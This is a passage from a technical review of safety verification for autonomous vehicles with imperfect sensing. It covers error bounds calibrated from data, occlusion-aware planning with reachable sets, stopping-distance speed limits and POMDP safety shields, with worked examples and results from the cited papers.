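| 25 | 9 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 20 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 21 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 21 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 21 cm | 336 hours |

Allowing more than 100 branches does not change the clearance, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branches appear.

With nine regions, the verified clearance was about 21 cm, a modest gain over the 20 cm from the best time-based limits. Both took roughly 200 hours. The errors stayed within the region limits in about 97% of the test drives. This is above the 95% target because adding up the failure probabilities counts a drive more than once if it breaks several limits. With only four regions, the clearance was about 16 cm, worse than with time-based limits. On the mountain car, the sets were a fifth smaller than the best time-based ones but took five times as long to compute.

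The 21 cm applies to simulated drives, and Geng and colleagues do not describe any reflected rays in them. To cover the reflective hallway, someone would have to record drives there along with the car's true position. The 95% also applies to a single corner. If each of ten corners independently had the full 5% chance of failure, the car would have only about a 60% chance of staying inside its computed sets on all ten. To get 99% over ten corners with nine regions each, a designer who split the allowed failure probability equally across all the regions would need about 9,000 calibration drives per corner.

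### Planning a route with better readings

Geng and colleagues take the controller as given and calculate how far its errors could carry the car. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead design the route and the controller together, accounting for sensor error as they do so. They fit a smooth function to recorded errors, which gives an error limit for every state. Their program then computes a route, a rule for correcting deviations from it, and a "tube" around the route that contains every deviation the errors could cause. The entire tube must stay clear of obstacles. Larger errors widen the tube, so the program tends to route the car through places where the sensor is accurate.

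In a simulated car park, an obstruction hid the middle from an overhead camera. The planned route went around the hidden area, while the route from a planner that assumed perfect sensing stayed in it for longer.

Leeman and colleagues also tested the method on simulated F1/10 data with 64 LiDAR values per scan. It was safe in 100% of runs, compared with the 93% that Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 for a method based on conformal prediction. The comparison is fairer because the data came from the older method's code, but Leeman and colleagues used the published 93% instead of rerunning that method.

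The guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed limit. In the car park, a limit fitted to 50 data points covered the error in 91.4% of 500 test states. Fitting it to 500 points raised this to 99%, and using 1,500 points brought no further improvement. The car violated a constraint in 1.6% of the simulated drives there, so the assumptions behind the guarantee cannot all have held.

The racing car could also choose its position to get a better view. Moving left reveals a right turn sooner but a left turn later, so it helps only if right turns are more likely or more dangerous. VISION-SLS does not account for this trade-off, because it plans among obstacles whose positions are already known.

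### Acting on the riskiest state that fits the reading

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the perception network and the controller unchanged and insert a correction between them. They train a second network to turn each reading into a set of states that could have produced it. This set is a learned version of the information set, based only on the latest reading. The correction picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the one in which the car ahead is closest, and gives the controller the values that a perfect sensor would report in that state.

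The correction was tested on lane keeping and cruise control in the CARLA simulator, with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Given perfect information, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned perception alone, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and these drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect information. The result depended heavily on the steering method. With one method the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather cases, and with another in only six.

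In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the learned set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues do not guarantee a probability that the set contains the true state, whereas *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses conformal prediction to build a set that does so with a chosen probability.

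The correction also requires that the states can be ranked by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Following distances can be ranked this way, since braking that is early enough for a car 20 m ahead is also early enough for one 30 m ahead. A hidden turn and a straight road can be ranked if nobody is behind the car on the straight road. The states can't be ranked if the hidden road may bend either left or right.

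### Roads missing from the recordings

All of these methods learn their error limits from recorded data. If the recordings contain only long straight hallways and the car then enters a hallway with a right turn, neither the network nor the error limit can respond to the difference in the ambiguous region at the start of the turn.

The resulting error can be calculated. Suppose a network estimates the clear distance ahead, up to a maximum of 10 m. The correct answer is 10 m in a long straight hallway and 6.5 m at the entrance to the turn. Since the reading is the same, the network gives the same estimate $y$ for both, and

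$$|y - 10| + |y - 6.5| \ge 3.5$$

If the error limit from the straight hallways is 10 cm and the estimate there is within it, the estimate at the turn is wrong by at least 3.4 m. Making the network more accurate on the recorded roads must make it less accurate on the missing one. This is consistent with the conformal rule, which applies only when new drives arise in the same way as the old ones. But the car can't detect from its readings that this condition has failed.

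A similar problem occurs when the recordings include a type of road but other types mostly determine the limit. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, using the shapes of 222 real road segments from the ring road in Braunschweig, Germany. They simulated 33,300 manoeuvres by a research vehicle, many of them with damaged steering or drive, and predicted how far the vehicle would stray from its planned path. These are control errors rather than sensor errors, but the same statistics apply.

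| | All segments | Straighter segments | Curvier segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One calibration for all | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate calibration for each group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With a single calibration, the predictions met the target overall but failed almost three times as often on the curvier segments as on the straighter ones. Calibrating the two groups separately removed the difference. Reuter and colleagues state that their method cannot support claims about situations outside the data.

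Separate calibration works here because the vehicle receives the curvature of the road ahead as an input. But at the entrance to the racing segment, the car can't tell whether to use the limit for straight hallways or the one for turns. To be safe, it would have to use a limit that covers every type of road consistent with its readings.

### Calibrating on many layouts

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get an error limit that extends to new places. A four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, using a network that draws a box around each obstacle. The robot enlarges the boxes by the error limit.

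Dixit and colleagues treat each room as one data point. A room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every chair from every position the researchers sampled. After calibration on about 400 rooms, the limit holds with the chosen probability in a new room, provided that the new room comes from the same distribution. They also set the limit somewhat stricter than the basic rule requires, leaving only a 1% chance that an unlucky selection of calibration rooms makes it too weak.

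Scoring the worst viewpoint also solves a problem the researchers call closed-loop distribution shift. Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, and the new route may lead to viewpoints that were rare in the recordings. In 100 new simulated rooms, their method kept the rate of missed obstacles below the permitted level, while a version that averaged over viewpoints exceeded it at every setting they tried.

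For the racing car, the equivalent would be calibrating on several hundred different tracks. The resulting limit could still fail to cover rare layouts. With 400 tracks and a 95% target, the basic rule sets the limit at the 381st-smallest score, which can be too small for the 19 tracks with the highest scores. If hidden turns occurred on only 19 of the 400 tracks, the limit might cover none of those turns.

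If hidden turns are common enough to count, the limit has to be large, because any single estimate of the clear distance is wrong by at least 1.75 m on one of the two roads. The best compromise is an estimate of 8.25 m with a limit of 1.75 m, so the car must allow for a wall 6.5 m ahead. This distance is correct for the turn but overcautious on the straight road. Better calibration therefore makes the car more cautious but does not help it distinguish the two roads, which is consistent with the theorem by Wan and colleagues.

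The robot in the chair experiments also treats space it has not yet observed as unknown instead of free, and its planner accepts only routes that are safe without relying on that space. This protects it from obstacles that its sensor could not yet have detected, although the guarantee assumes that nothing in the room moves.

### Checking the assumptions during a drive

A car can detect some broken assumptions while it is driving. The vehicle in the Braunschweig study diagnoses its own faults and predicts its deviation before each manoeuvre. In one example with badly damaged steering, the predicted deviation for a sharp lane change was up to 87 cm, but there was only 75 cm of room on each side, so the planner chose a gentler lane change. If no option had been acceptable, the vehicle would have stopped in its lane. Lindemann and colleagues describe monitors that use conformal prediction to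 forecast, partway through a drive, whether the rest of it will violate a safety requirement.

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar readings might notice fog or an implausible pattern of missing rays, but not a hidden turn.

The car can, however, check its estimate afterwards. If it estimated 10 m of clear road at the entrance and the front ray starts to shorten 1.5 m later, the facing wall was 6.5 m from the entrance and the estimate was off by 3.5 m. One such error may be bad luck. But if a 95% limit is valid, the probability of five or more failures in twenty independent drives is about 0.3%, so that many failures would be a good reason to stop relying on the limit. Leeman and colleagues note that a new environment then requires only a new error limit, not retraining of the whole system.

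This helps on later drives. On the first drive into an unfamiliar turn, the car gets no warning until a reading changes, and its speed then determines whether it can still avoid the wall.

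## Choosing a speed the visible road can support

A car that can always stop within its sensor's range doesn't need to predict the road beyond that range, as long as nothing is moving towards the car. Its highest safe speed then depends only on the sensor's range, the car's reaction time and its brakes.

### Stopping within the visible distance

Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$. It starts to brake a time $t_r$ after an obstacle comes into view and then slows down at a constant rate $b$. It covers $v t_r$ before braking and $v^2/2b$ while braking, so it stops within the visible distance $R$ if

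$$v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le R$$

Solving for the highest speed that satisfies this gives

$$v_{\max} = b\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2R}{b}} - t_r\right)$$

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 5 m/s², a visible distance of 50 m allows 17.9 m/s (64 km/h) and 100 m allows 27.0 m/s (97 km/h). Doubling the distance raises the speed by only about half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

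Each row of the next table changes one condition.

| Condition | Highest speed, 50 m | Highest speed, 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, stationary obstacle | 17.9 m/s | 27.0 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 14.6 m/s | 21.7 m/s |
| Sensor detects the obstacle at 70% of its range | 14.4 m/s | 21.9 m/s |
| Oncoming car at the same speed that also brakes | 11.6 m/s | 17.9 m/s |
| Oncoming car that stays at 14 m/s | 7.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

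Late detection reduces the allowable speed here as much as a wet road does. When both occur with a 50 m range, the limit falls to 11.8 m/s. Slow processing has a smaller effect, since an extra half-second of reaction time lowers the limit at 50 m from 17.9 to 16.1 m/s.

The last two rows describe a road with room for only one car. If an oncoming car brakes equally, each car has half the distance to stop. If the oncoming car doesn't brake, the speed in the table only ensures that the first car has stopped by the time it is hit. Roboticists call this passive safety. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes it as a weak guarantee because the stopped car can still be hit.

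### Deriving sensor requirements from a speed

The distance $R$ in the formula has to be the distance at which the software reliably detects an obstacle, which may be much shorter than the LiDAR's range. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, calculate this distance for Depth Clustering, a program that finds obstacles by geometry instead of a neural network. In their example, the LiDAR is 2.18 m above the road and has 64 laser beams, one above another. At a distance $D$, a beam that points down at an angle $\xi$ is at height

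$$H(D) = 2.184 - D\tan\xi$$

The program works upwards through the points the beams hit. A line from one point to the next is horizontal on a flat road and vertical on the face of an upright obstacle. The program reports an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two beams hit the face, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more and the program always reports the obstacle. If only one beam hits the face, detection depends on how high that point is and how far it is from the last ground point.

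As a simplified example, suppose the 64 beams are evenly spaced over the sensor's 20-degree vertical field, about 0.32 degrees apart. An obstacle is certain to get two hits if it is taller than twice the gap between beams. For a 30 cm obstacle, this holds only up to about 27 m away, although the sensor's range is 75 m. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, a detection distance of 27 m supports a speed of only 12.2 m/s. To drive at 17.9 m/s, the car would have to detect the obstacle at 50 m, which requires beams about 0.17 degrees apart, or nearly twice as many over the same field.

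A designer can therefore start with the smallest obstacle a safety standard covers and calculate either a speed limit for a given LiDAR or the LiDAR needed for a given speed. Bansal and colleagues extend the calculation to sloping surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in measured distance. The calculation does not cover fog, rain, dust or smoke, or surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

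The researchers tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The recordings contained 7,565 instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic check confirmed 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 of these, they judged that the dataset's label was larger than the object or misplaced, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two boxes. They counted no missed obstacles. This result depends partly on their judgement, and many of the instances are the same object in successive frames.

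The check accepted distance estimates that were up to 10 cm plus 5% too long. An obstacle reported at 50 m could be only 47.5 m away, which lowers the safe speed from 17.9 to 17.4 m/s. A follow-up, *Perception Simplex* (2022), uses the verified detector to avoid collisions when the main detection software fails.

### Traffic beyond the sensing edge

At a junction, a car may be approaching from the side, out of sensor range or behind a building. Stopping in that car's lane isn't safe, so the stopping-distance formula is not enough. The highway rule that Prebet and colleagues proved doesn't help either, because it requires knowing the other car's position and speed.

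Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, replace the unknown car with a set that contains every car that could plausibly be there. They treat space beyond the sensor's range in the same way as occlusion, the hiding of part of the scene behind an object. Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the edges that matter.** The program lays the visible area over a map of the lanes and marks each place where a lane crosses its boundary. It keeps an edge only if traffic could enter the visible area there, has right of way and could reach or cross the car's route. It ignores traffic behind the car in its own lane.
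2. **Place a hypothetical vehicle at each edge.** The vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, with a heading up to 22.5 degrees to either side of a central direction and a speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit.
3. **Compute where it could be.** The program does this for each short interval until the car's planned manoeuvre would end.
4. **Test the planned trajectory.** The program accepts a trajectory only if it ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, and avoids all of these sets throughout.

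Step 3 combines two limits. The first comes from tyre grip. If a vehicle starts at position $s$ with velocity $v$ and can accelerate by at most $a$ in any direction, then after time $t$ it is inside a circle with

$$\text{centre } s + vt \quad\text{and}\quad \text{radius } \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

With $a = 10$ m/s² and a starting speed of 15.4 m/s (10% over a speed limit of 14 m/s), the circle after one second is centred 15.4 m ahead and has a radius of 5 m. The second limit assumes that the vehicle follows its lane and never exceeds its maximum speed, so it can't have gone more than 15.4 m in that second. The program keeps only the area that satisfies both limits.

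Because the hypothetical vehicle may be stationary, the set for that moment includes everything from the edge to 15.4 m beyond it. A vehicle hidden farther back would not get as far, so the set covers it too. In the car's own lane, the worst case is a stationary vehicle just beyond the edge, so the stopping-distance formula applies again.

### Why a fail-safe manoeuvre is always available

The safety argument is an induction over planning steps, which are a tenth of a second apart. The car must start with one verified fail-safe manoeuvre. At each step, the planner looks for a new trajectory with a tenth of a second of normal driving followed by a complete fail-safe manoeuvre.

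If the new trajectory passes the test, the car drives the first part and still has a verified manoeuvre for when that part ends. If no new trajectory passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre verified in the previous step. In both cases it follows a verified trajectory, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

The older manoeuvre remains valid because the sets already include everything the hidden traffic could do after the older readings were taken. If a truck then blocks the view, the search for a new trajectory may fail, but the old one is still safe. Unlike the racing car's induction over road segments, this induction doesn't guarantee progress, and it would still hold if the car stopped permanently.

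The end of the manoeuvre must be safe. Stopping fully is usually enough while the car is in its own lane, but once the car has begun to cross or merge, it must clear the other lane or leave the traffic there enough time to react.

Gentler braking makes a safe stop harder to verify. A car braking from 9 m/s at 4 m/s² stops in 2.25 s, during which a hypothetical car at 15.4 m/s covers 35 m. At 2 m/s², the stop takes 4.5 s and the hypothetical car covers 69 m, so the set of positions it could occupy is more likely to block the route. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise, although their simulated car could brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency.

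### Three simulated junctions

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their planner at three simulated junctions based on or inspired by real ones in Germany. The car had a desired speed of 9 m/s and an error-free sensor with a 50 m range.

In the first scenario, the car turned onto a main road with a speed limit of 14 m/s. A shipping container, which the researchers had doubled in size, blocked the view to one side until the car was about 2 m from the lane. A planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed for 2.1 s, detected an approaching car and braked as hard as it could, but too late to prevent a collision unless the other driver reacted in time. When the planner also considered hypothetical traffic, the car slowed down earlier and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, the car could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

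In the second scenario, a building hid one arm of a crossroads. The car slowed considerably but crossed without stopping. The real junction has traffic lights, which suggests this much caution is reasonable there.

The third scenario added a moving vehicle that temporarily hid one of the lanes. The car slowed more than it had without that vehicle. Part of the hidden lane had been visible and empty shortly before, but the planner didn't use this information.

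In all three scenarios, the planner used a fail-safe manoeuvre even when there was no other traffic. Orzechowski and colleagues attribute this to their simple method of choosing the intended speed, and expect that a planner that slows down earlier would rarely need the manoeuvre. The simulations show that the method works in three difficult cases with perfect sensing, but they don't show how it would perform on a real car.

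### Remembering which areas were empty

A planner with memory can rule out some of the hypothetical traffic. Suppose it sees that the nearest 30 m of a side road are empty just before a truck blocks its view of them. Without memory, it would have to assume that a hidden car could be right beside the junction, but with memory it can assume that any car there must have entered from more than 30 m away. At 15.4 m/s, that car would need 1.9 s to reach the junction, and after one second the nearest 14.6 m would still certainly be empty.

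Once an area is out of view, the planner shrinks the part it treats as clear as fast as traffic could fill it. Wang, Burger and Stiller track hidden areas over time in this way in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*. Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues do the same in *Foresee the Unseen* for hidden obstacles of different shapes and orientations.

How much earlier frames help depends on the scene. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, generated thousands of possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians in eight recorded Waymo scenes. They traced each one back in time and discarded it if it would have had to pass through space that was visible and empty. Using 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 18% of the possibilities on average, with a range from 5% to 35%. It removed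 more of the pedestrians (22%) than of the vehicles (18%), because a vehicle can have come from farther away along a hidden stretch of road.

Tan and colleagues then searched for hidden vehicles that would collide with the car's planned route. They found some in six of the eight scenes, and in each case they also found a response that avoided the collision. Unlike a set-based method, their search covers only a finite sample, so it can't rule out a more dangerous hidden vehicle.

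Memory also makes detection errors more serious. If the sensor misses a car on the side road and the planner records the road as empty, the planner rules out a car that is there. *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties* (Theunisse, 2024) examines how such planners perform when perception is imperfect. Other vehicles can supply some of the missing information. In *Share the Unseen* (2025), Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues have vehicles share which areas they have observed, so each one has to allow for less hidden traffic.

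### Speeding, maps and blame

A self-driving car that allowed for every possible speed of a hidden car might never cross a junction, because however far away the hidden car is, some speed would bring it there in time for a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, describes this problem and addresses it by defining what counts as an unreasonable speed for a hidden vehicle and taking that into account when assigning blame.

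The maximum speed assumed for hidden cars strongly affects whether a crossing is judged safe. Suppose a car starts from rest at a junction and accelerates at 2 m/s², so that it takes 3.16 s to travel the 10 m needed to clear the crossing lane. A hidden car 50 m away, travelling at 15.4 m/s (10% over a 14 m/s limit), arrives after 3.25 s, so the crossing is just safe. If the hidden car is 30% over the limit, it arrives after 2.75 s, and the cars collide unless its driver brakes. The safety proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes hidden cars are at most 10% over the limit. On a road with a 28 m/s limit, the same crossing requires a view of about 97 m even if nobody exceeds the limit by more than 10%.

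Orzechowski and colleagues use blame similarly, excluding states that are physically impossible or could lead only to accidents that would not be their car's fault. This makes driving practical, but it weakens the guarantee from "no collision" to "no collision that is the car's fault".

Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, point out that many planners based on game theory assume every driver is aware of every other vehicle. When a truck hides two cars from each other, neither driver has a reason to slow down for the other. A planner that relies on the hidden driver giving way can therefore be wrong even if that driver is careful and obeys the law.

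The program also assumes that the map is correct. If the map leaves out a side road, the program places no hypothetical vehicle there, and if it gives the wrong right of way, the program may discard an edge that matters. The three simulated tests included only vehicles that followed lanes, so they provide little evidence about how the program would handle a child stepping out from between parked cars.

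### Weighing risk instead of excluding it

Treating possible hidden traffic as a strict constraint can make a car very slow or stop it. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) note that strict constraints can leave the planner with no way forward in places with many hidden areas. They instead treat possible hidden traffic as a penalty to balance against progress, so the planner can still choose the least risky option when none is completely safe.

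Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, train a neural network to estimate the risk at each point along the road. Their planner adds a cost

$$C_{\text{risk}} = \sum_i R_i v_i^2$$

where $R_i$ is the estimated risk at a point and $v_i$ the speed there. Halving the speed cuts a point's contribution to a quarter, so the car tends to slow down where the risk is high. Because recordings contain few close encounters with hidden vehicles, the researchers generated additional ones in which a hidden vehicle deliberately gets in the car's way.

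They compared planners on 100 recorded Waymo scenes. The shortest time to collision during a scene averaged 3.6 s for a planner that ignored hidden traffic, 4.4 s for one with a speed limit based on reachable sets, and 7.7 s for one that used the learned risk map. The learned planner averaged only 4.9 s when the generated encounters were left out of its training data. In these tests, the planner changed only its speed along a fixed path while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so the results are evidence of larger safety margins but do not show whether the planner would reduce crashes.

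Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, do count collisions. They simulated a car approaching a junction where a parked truck hid pedestrians, who stepped out at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. Their own controller uses a table of the estimated probability $\Psi$ that the car will remain safe from each position and speed. They filled the table by simulating many drives. If $\Psi$ falls below the required level $1-\epsilon$, the controller must choose an acceleration that satisfies

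$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -0.2\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

For example, if the required probability is 90% and the current probability is 85%, the controller has to raise it by at least one percentage point per second. The researchers prove that under this rule the probability stays at or above the required level throughout the drive, provided that it starts there, the model is right and a suitable acceleration is always available.

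The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the travel time for three starting points. Each percentage comes from 50 runs.

| Controller | 180 m away, 2 m/s | 120 m away, 6 m/s | 60 m away, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit (90%, 95%, 90%) | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any detected risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
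| Reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Learned driving network | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Holds a target speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The controller with the probability limit was about as safe as the most cautious ones and took between half and three-quarters as long as the one that braked at any detected risk. The differences of a few percentage points between the safest controllers are weak evidence that one is safer than another, because one collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%. The learned network did much worse than the cautious controllers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the test may have differed too much from its training.

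The planner based on reachable sets should have had no collisions, but it had them in up to 18% of runs. Wang and colleagues explain that its model of the car's motion was slightly inaccurate. A worst-case method loses its guarantee when the car doesn't brake as the model predicts, so it needs a margin for that error too. The comparison also favours the probability limit, because the researchers calculated its table with the same pedestrian behaviour as in the test. On a street where pedestrians appear more often, the true probability of safety would be lower than the table indicates.

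Risk-based planners can drive faster because they allow speeds at which some hidden vehicles or pedestrians would cause a crash. They do not show which roads or junctions are safe in the worst case, and a rare danger may have too little weight to slow the car.

Some planners combine the two approaches. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates one trajectory to make progress and another as a safe fallback, with speed limits that depend on the estimated risk. Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, combine risk estimates with memory of hidden areas. They found that their method balanced safety and traffic flow better in simulation, but say it still needs testing on real roads.

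### A controller that can only steer

All of these methods require control over the car's speed, which the racing controller doesn't have. The car itself could stop in time. In Ivanov and colleagues' model, the motor stops driving the car forward when the throttle falls from 16 to 4, and the speed then follows $\dot v = -1.633\,v$. From 2.4 m/s, the car would roll another

$$\frac{2.4}{1.633} \approx 1.5 \text{ m}$$

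which is well within its 5 m sensor range. With brakes capable of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the stopping-distance formula would even allow 5.9 m/s. But the throttle is fixed, so a stop can't serve as the fail-safe manoeuvre.

The car can't wait by driving in a circle either. At a steering angle of 15 degrees, the bicycle model gives a turning radius of $0.45/\tan 15^\circ \approx 1.7$ m, which is more than the width of the hallway. The car has to keep going and take whatever turn comes next. Ivanov and colleagues proved that this is safe for their five types of segment.

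That proof would not cover a hallway with a dead end, because no steering angle could prevent a crash by the time the end wall came within range. A car that could brake would stop in front of the wall without recognising what kind of road it was on. Braking can therefore protect against stationary obstacles missing from the list of possible roads, as long as nothing is following too closely. To get this protection, a designer has to let the network control the throttle or add a separate component that can override it.

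## Blocking actions that are unsafe in any situation the car cannot exclude

A separate component that can override the controller could make the racing car stop for a dead end. One such component is a shield, which blocks any action the controller proposes unless a calculation made in advance shows that the car can stay safe afterwards. The controller chooses freely among the remaining actions, so it can be an unverified neural network. But the shield relies on the same short-range sensor as the controller, so it also has to work without knowing which road the car is on.

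### A road with two possible bends

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a list of states, a list of actions and a list of possible readings, together with two sets of probabilities:

- $P(z'\mid z,u)$ is the probability that action $u$ takes the car from state $z$ to state $z'$.
- $O(o\mid z)$ is the probability that the sensor gives reading $o$ in state $z$.

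"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A POMDP used for training also assigns a reward to each step.

Suppose a road bends either left or right, and the sensor shows the direction only within 3 m of the bend. The car needs half a second to swing into the bend. At 4 m/s it must start steering 2 m before the bend, when it already has the direction. At 7 m/s it must start 3.5 m before the bend, when the readings are still the same on both roads. (These figures are invented.)

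A small POMDP can represent this. Far from the bend, the car chooses to approach at 4 or 7 m/s. At 3.5 m before the bend, it can steer left, steer right or carry on. If it carries on at 4 m/s, it reaches 2 m before the bend, where the sensor reading shows which way the bend goes and the car must steer. The car crashes if it steers the wrong way, carries on too long, or steers too early by turning at the 3.5 m point while driving at 4 m/s. The two layouts give eight states on the road, plus one for a crash and one for getting through the bend.

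### Updating the information set

The information set $I$ starts with both layouts. After each action $u$ and reading $o$, the shield replaces it with

$$I' = \{\, z' : O(o\mid z')>0 \text{ and } P(z'\mid z,u)>0 \text{ for some } z\in I \,\}$$

In words, the shield collects every state that the action could have led to and keeps those that could have produced the new reading.

If the car approaches at 4 m/s, the sensor reading at the 3.5 m point is the same on both roads, so both stay in the set of possible roads. The car continues straight until the sensor shows a left bend, which rules out the right-hand road. If the car approaches at 7 m/s, both roads are also in the set at the 3.5 m point, but the car has to steer there.

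Many methods also track how likely each state is. This probability distribution is called the belief, and the information set contains the states whose probability is above zero. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) explain in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that only the information set matters if a designer tolerates no risk. A right-hand bend found on one road in a million then restricts the car as much as one found on every second road.

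### The winning region

The winning region contains the information sets from which the car can stay safe. For a small problem, a program can find it by elimination:

1. Start with every information set that does not include a crash.
2. Remove any set in which each available action could lead to a crash or to a set already removed.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In the example, the first pass removes the set in which the car is at the 3.5 m point at 7 m/s and the road may bend either way. Steering left crashes on one road, steering right crashes on the other, and carrying on crashes on both. The next pass keeps the starting set because the car can still choose 4 m/s. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible results are in the winning region.

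| Information set | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the bend, left or right | 4 m/s | 7 m/s |
| 3.5 m before, at 4 m/s, left or right | ahead | left, right |
| 3.5 m before, at 7 m/s, left or right | none | all |
| 2 m before, at 4 m/s, left | left | ahead, right |
| 2 m before, at 4 m/s, right | right | ahead, left |

The shield blocks 7 m/s well before a crash becomes unavoidable. At that speed the car could still take either bend if the direction were known, but no single action is still viable on both roads. If a map ruled out the right-hand bend, the starting set would contain one state and the shield would permit both speeds.

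A car that never moves would also satisfy this definition. Junges and colleagues therefore require the car both to avoid every bad state and to reach its goal with probability one.

### Computing the region for larger problems

Ten states form 1,023 non-empty sets, and each additional state roughly doubles that number. Checking every set soon becomes impossible, so Junges and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a long list of logical conditions.

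The solver looks for a rule that always responds to the same reading in the same way. The rule must have at least one action for every reading, never lead to a bad state, and leave a path to the goal from every state it could reach. If the solver finds such a rule, every information set from which the rule works belongs to the winning region.

Such simple rules are not always enough. In a small maze from the study, three corridors give the same reading, and the goal is at the bottom of the middle one. A robot in an outer corridor must go up first and later go down the middle corridor, so it must respond to the same reading in two different ways. The program solves this by saving each rule it finds as a "shortcut" that later rules can use. It first finds a rule for a robot at the top of the maze, and can then solve the outer corridors with "go up, then follow the earlier rule". The program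 works backwards from the goal in this way until it finds nothing new.

The tests ran the program on one laptop core with a 15-minute limit and compared it with a standard tool that analyses the information sets directly. The table gives some of the results.

| Task on a grid | States | Information sets | First safe rule | Final region | Standard tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid fixed traps | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | under 1 s | 30 s | out of memory |
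| Collect rocks, small | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 17 s | 19 s | 400 s |
| Collect rocks, larger | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 226 s | 753 s | out of time |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 40 s | 745 s | out of time |

If the program stops before it has found the whole winning region, the shield is still safe but blocks more actions than necessary.

The racing hallway would be a much larger problem. Dividing an 8 m by 1.5 m stretch into 5 cm squares and the heading into steps of 10 degrees gives 172,800 states for one layout and 864,000 for five. Even this grid is coarse. To keep the guarantee, the model would also have to include, for each action, every square the real car might reach.

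### Learning with a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined these shields with five reinforcement learning methods on six grid tasks from the earlier study, including avoiding traps, evading a faster robot and travelling with limited fuel. Each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

The evaluation of REINFORCE, one of the methods, included a count of the episodes in which the agent broke the safety requirement. The figures are averages over the six tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each.

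| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros were expected because the agents learned in the same model that the program used to compute the shields. They confirm that the software works but provide no evidence about an environment that differs from the model. The last two rows are more informative. An agent that always has a shield never experiences the results of the blocked actions, so it has little reason to learn to avoid them. When the researchers phased out the shield, the agent learned to avoid nearly all of those actions.

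Agents that received the information set as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid with traps without knowing exactly where it was. Its network estimated a score of 784 for moving south and 733 for moving west. Moving south was better from some of its possible positions but led to a trap from another. The agent moved south and later hit a trap. A shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from that one position, whatever the average score.

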